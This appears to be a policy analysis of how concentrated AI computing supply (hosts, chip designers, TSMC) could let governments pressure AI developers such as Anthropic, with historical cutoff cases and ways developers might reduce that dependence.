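Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. The index is 10,000 for a single supplier and 1,000 for ten equal ones. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

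| Layer | Largest shares | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI computing, worldwide | Google 25%; Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 46% together | About 1,200 | About 8 |
| Designers of the chips the five developers use | Nvidia 63%, Google 25%, Amazon 9%, AMD 3% | About 4,700 | About 2 |
| Makers of AI chips, worldwide | TSMC over 95% | Over 9,000 | About 1 |

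The ownership shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and from a related estimate that the five largest owners' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

The designers' shares are partly guesswork, based on the assumptions that DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use each designer's chips in the same proportions as their parent companies own them, and that the chips Anthropic does not get from Amazon's designers are half Nvidia's and half Google's. Other plausible assumptions give an index between about 4,100 and 5,200. Nvidia's share of the five developers' computing is close to its share of the world's, about 65%.

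Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading chips for all four designers. The main exception worldwide is Huawei, whose chips are less than 5% of the total. The five developers therefore depend on three designers for about 97% of their computing, and all three depend on TSMC.

Pressure may work faster through a hosting company than through Nvidia, even though chip supply is more concentrated. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips but has little control over those already running in other companies' data centers, while a host can cut off a customer the same day. A single developer may also depend on one host much more than the worldwide index suggests. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents for Anthropic, roughly 40% of the computing Anthropic used.

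### Pressure through a host

Suppose officials want a developer to drop a restriction on how the government may use its model. They tell the developer's computing supplier that it will lose government business if it keeps serving the developer. The supplier can then delay new capacity, raise its price or end the service. The developer may never receive an order that it could challenge in court, and it may not know why the supplier acted.

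The law offers some protection against this. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. The group still had to show coercion, and in 2025 an appeals court held that the regulator was immune from damages.

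Hegseth tried this kind of pressure openly in February 2026, when he told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so his demand applied to Anthropic's two main hosts at the time. The statutes he relied on did not give him the authority to ban all business with the company.

In early March, the hosts Microsoft, Google and Amazon followed the statutes rather than the announcement, and each said that customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google signed a new hosting agreement with Anthropic that same month and Amazon signed one in April. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion under Google's agreement and $110.0 billion under Amazon's.

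Those sums partly explain why the threat failed. Amazon's agreement averages about $11 billion a year, which exceeds the total ceiling of the Pentagon cloud contract that four companies share. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and a judge suspended Hegseth's announcement within a month. A host would have had much less reason to stand by a small developer, or to ignore an order that was clearly lawful.

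SpaceX may be easier to influence because it depends heavily on government business. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Either company can end one of their two supply agreements on 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the other from March. An official could therefore threaten SpaceX's launch business to press SpaceX to end them, as the contracts allow, though SpaceX would lose its largest customer.

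Officials can also use a host without interrupting its service, as they did when Amazon's warning led to the June order against Fable 5. A host might receive a secret demand for records of how a developer uses its machines, much as AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA. The developer might never learn of this monitoring, though it would notice a cutoff at once.

### When suppliers have cut off customers

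In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The pressure came from journalists, employees and investors rather than from the US government. The case shows that a large host will sometimes cut off even a government customer, and can do so selectively. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon instead, so Microsoft's decision may have had little effect on the surveillance.

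Amazon removed WikiLeaks from its servers in December 2010, while the site was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman had contacted Amazon about the site the day before. Amazon said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and that the government's inquiry was not the reason for the removal. No court or agency had ordered the removal, so WikiLeaks had no official decision to appeal. It found other hosts within days.

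Formal sanctions have clearer effects. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. American sanctions make it a crime to provide services to a listed person, so a company has little choice even if it sympathizes with the customer.

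Huawei's case most resembles an order to a whole layer of suppliers. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department required manufacturers anywhere in the world to get a licence before using American equipment to make chips Huawei had designed. TSMC, which had earned about a seventh of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, stopped accepting Huawei's orders almost immediately and stopped shipping to it in September. Huawei could not simply switch to another advanced manufacturer, because the others used American equipment too.

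Huawei was a foreign company that many American politicians considered a threat, and officials might find it harder to justify such a rule against an American developer. But TSMC's response is still informative, because it gave up a very large customer within four months on a foreign government's orders. Hegseth's announcement had no such legal force, and Anthropic's hosts mostly continued to host it.

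### Accidental outages

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of online services for much of the day, including Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity. Two automated programs that updated internet addresses had interfered with each other and left the entry for a widely used database service blank. Otherwise unrelated companies failed together because they rented from the same Amazon region.

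The outage is good evidence that developers are exposed to the same accidents, but a government could keep a developer cut off until it agreed to a demand, whereas Amazon wanted to end the outage as quickly as possible. An official could also single out one developer, while the fault affected customers indiscriminately. Leaving the developer's competitors running would give them a reason to stay quiet.

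A company can protect itself from a fault in Virginia by keeping a second copy of its service in Oregon, but if Amazon owns both sites, a government can close both with one instruction to Amazon. A measure based on outage records would count the two sites as separate and so overstate developers' independence from the government.

### Computers the government owns

The Department of Energy both funds the national laboratories and provides their computing. It owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and under the Genesis Mission it plans to make laboratory machines part of a shared platform for AI research. Outside researchers compete for time on the department's open machines, and even multi-year awards need annual renewal.

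A performer that trained its models on these machines would depend on one department for both its money and its computing. If officials withheld both, no commercial host would lose revenue or have a contract to defend. The performer's model weights would also be on government storage. Contractors such as universities run most of the laboratories, and their managers might object to an improper instruction, but the department owns the machines and can replace the contractors.

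This dependence is still small for the leading developers, because the government's machines are small compared with what they use. El Capitan, the Livermore laboratory's largest supercomputer, has 44,544 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 on the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI uses for comparison. Together, the chips equal about 4% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced a much larger machine, Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, it would equal about 250,000 H100s, or a fifth of Anthropic's total.

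Government computing could still increase the number of performers, since few universities can afford to rent tens of thousands of chips. A programme could get that benefit with less dependence by giving performers money to rent from hosts of their choice. An official who wanted to stop the work would then need to cut off the money or persuade several hosts, whereas on a shared government machine the official would only need to change the schedule.

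The department has also offered federal land in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for private AI data centres. A developer using one of these sites could own its computers but rent the land from the government.

### Four ways to reduce the dependence

| Protection | If one supplier withdraws | If the government orders every supplier to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Several hosts and chip designers | Strong, given spare capacity and money | Very little |
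| The developer's own data centres | Strong against hosts, weaker against chip suppliers | Existing machines keep running, but new chips stop |
| Long contracts | Moderate, because withdrawal is expensive | Very little, because the law usually excuses the supplier |
| Facilities abroad | Moderate | Depends on whether the owner and its chips are beyond American control |

Anthropic is the best example of a developer with several suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that moves work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also added capacity quickly. Its computing bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.9 billion, and about half of that paid for short-term capacity. If Anthropic lost one host and others were free to sell to it, it could probably replace much of the lost capacity within months.

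But this flexibility is expensive. The short-term capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors report that it was one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's $567 million operating loss that quarter. A developer with less money, or with software written for only one kind of chip, would find it much harder to move.

Having four hosts would give Anthropic little protection against an instruction to all Pentagon contractors, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX were all on the Pentagon's May 2026 list of classified suppliers, as was Nvidia. Suppose each host has a 10% chance of dropping Anthropic in a given year for its own reasons. The chance that all four do so independently is one in 10,000. If there is also a 2% chance of an order that makes all four drop Anthropic, the chance of losing them all is slightly over 2%. As in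 the beta-factor model, adding a fifth host would barely change that.

Developers that own their data centres, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, have no host that officials could pressure, but they still need new chips. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a developer that could not buy chips for a year might end it with a quarter of the capacity of a competitor it had matched at the start. Google designs many of its own chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia, but a government order to TSMC, which manufactures them, could still cut off its supply.

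Anthropic has begun a similar effort called Anthropic Direct, with $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases. It will still depend on its partners to secure the land and power and manage the buildings. The government can also still send orders directly to a developer that owns or leases its data centres.

Long contracts give suppliers a financial reason to keep serving a developer. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but they earn the money only once they deliver that capacity. A supplier that stopped providing it would lose that income and might owe damages, unless it was complying with an order under the Defense Production Act.

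Some of the contracts also depend on official decisions. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or are conditional on factors such as the supplier's financing, buildings or "regulatory approvals". Nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027. An agency that wanted to slow Anthropic down could delay an approval without mentioning the company.

American officials may still control the chips that a developer uses in a foreign data centre. OpenAI plans to use a site in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to G42, an Emirati company. Epoch AI expects the site to have about 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. G42 needs American export licences for advanced Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department can refuse further licences. OpenAI is also an American company and would have to obey a lawful order wherever its computers were.

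To escape those controls, a developer would need a foreign owner and chips made without American designs or equipment. Huawei is the main large supplier that comes close. The developer would also give another government power over its computing. A foreign host might help more with exposure than with refusal, because an American secrecy order would not normally bind its staff, who might be free to report what they had seen.
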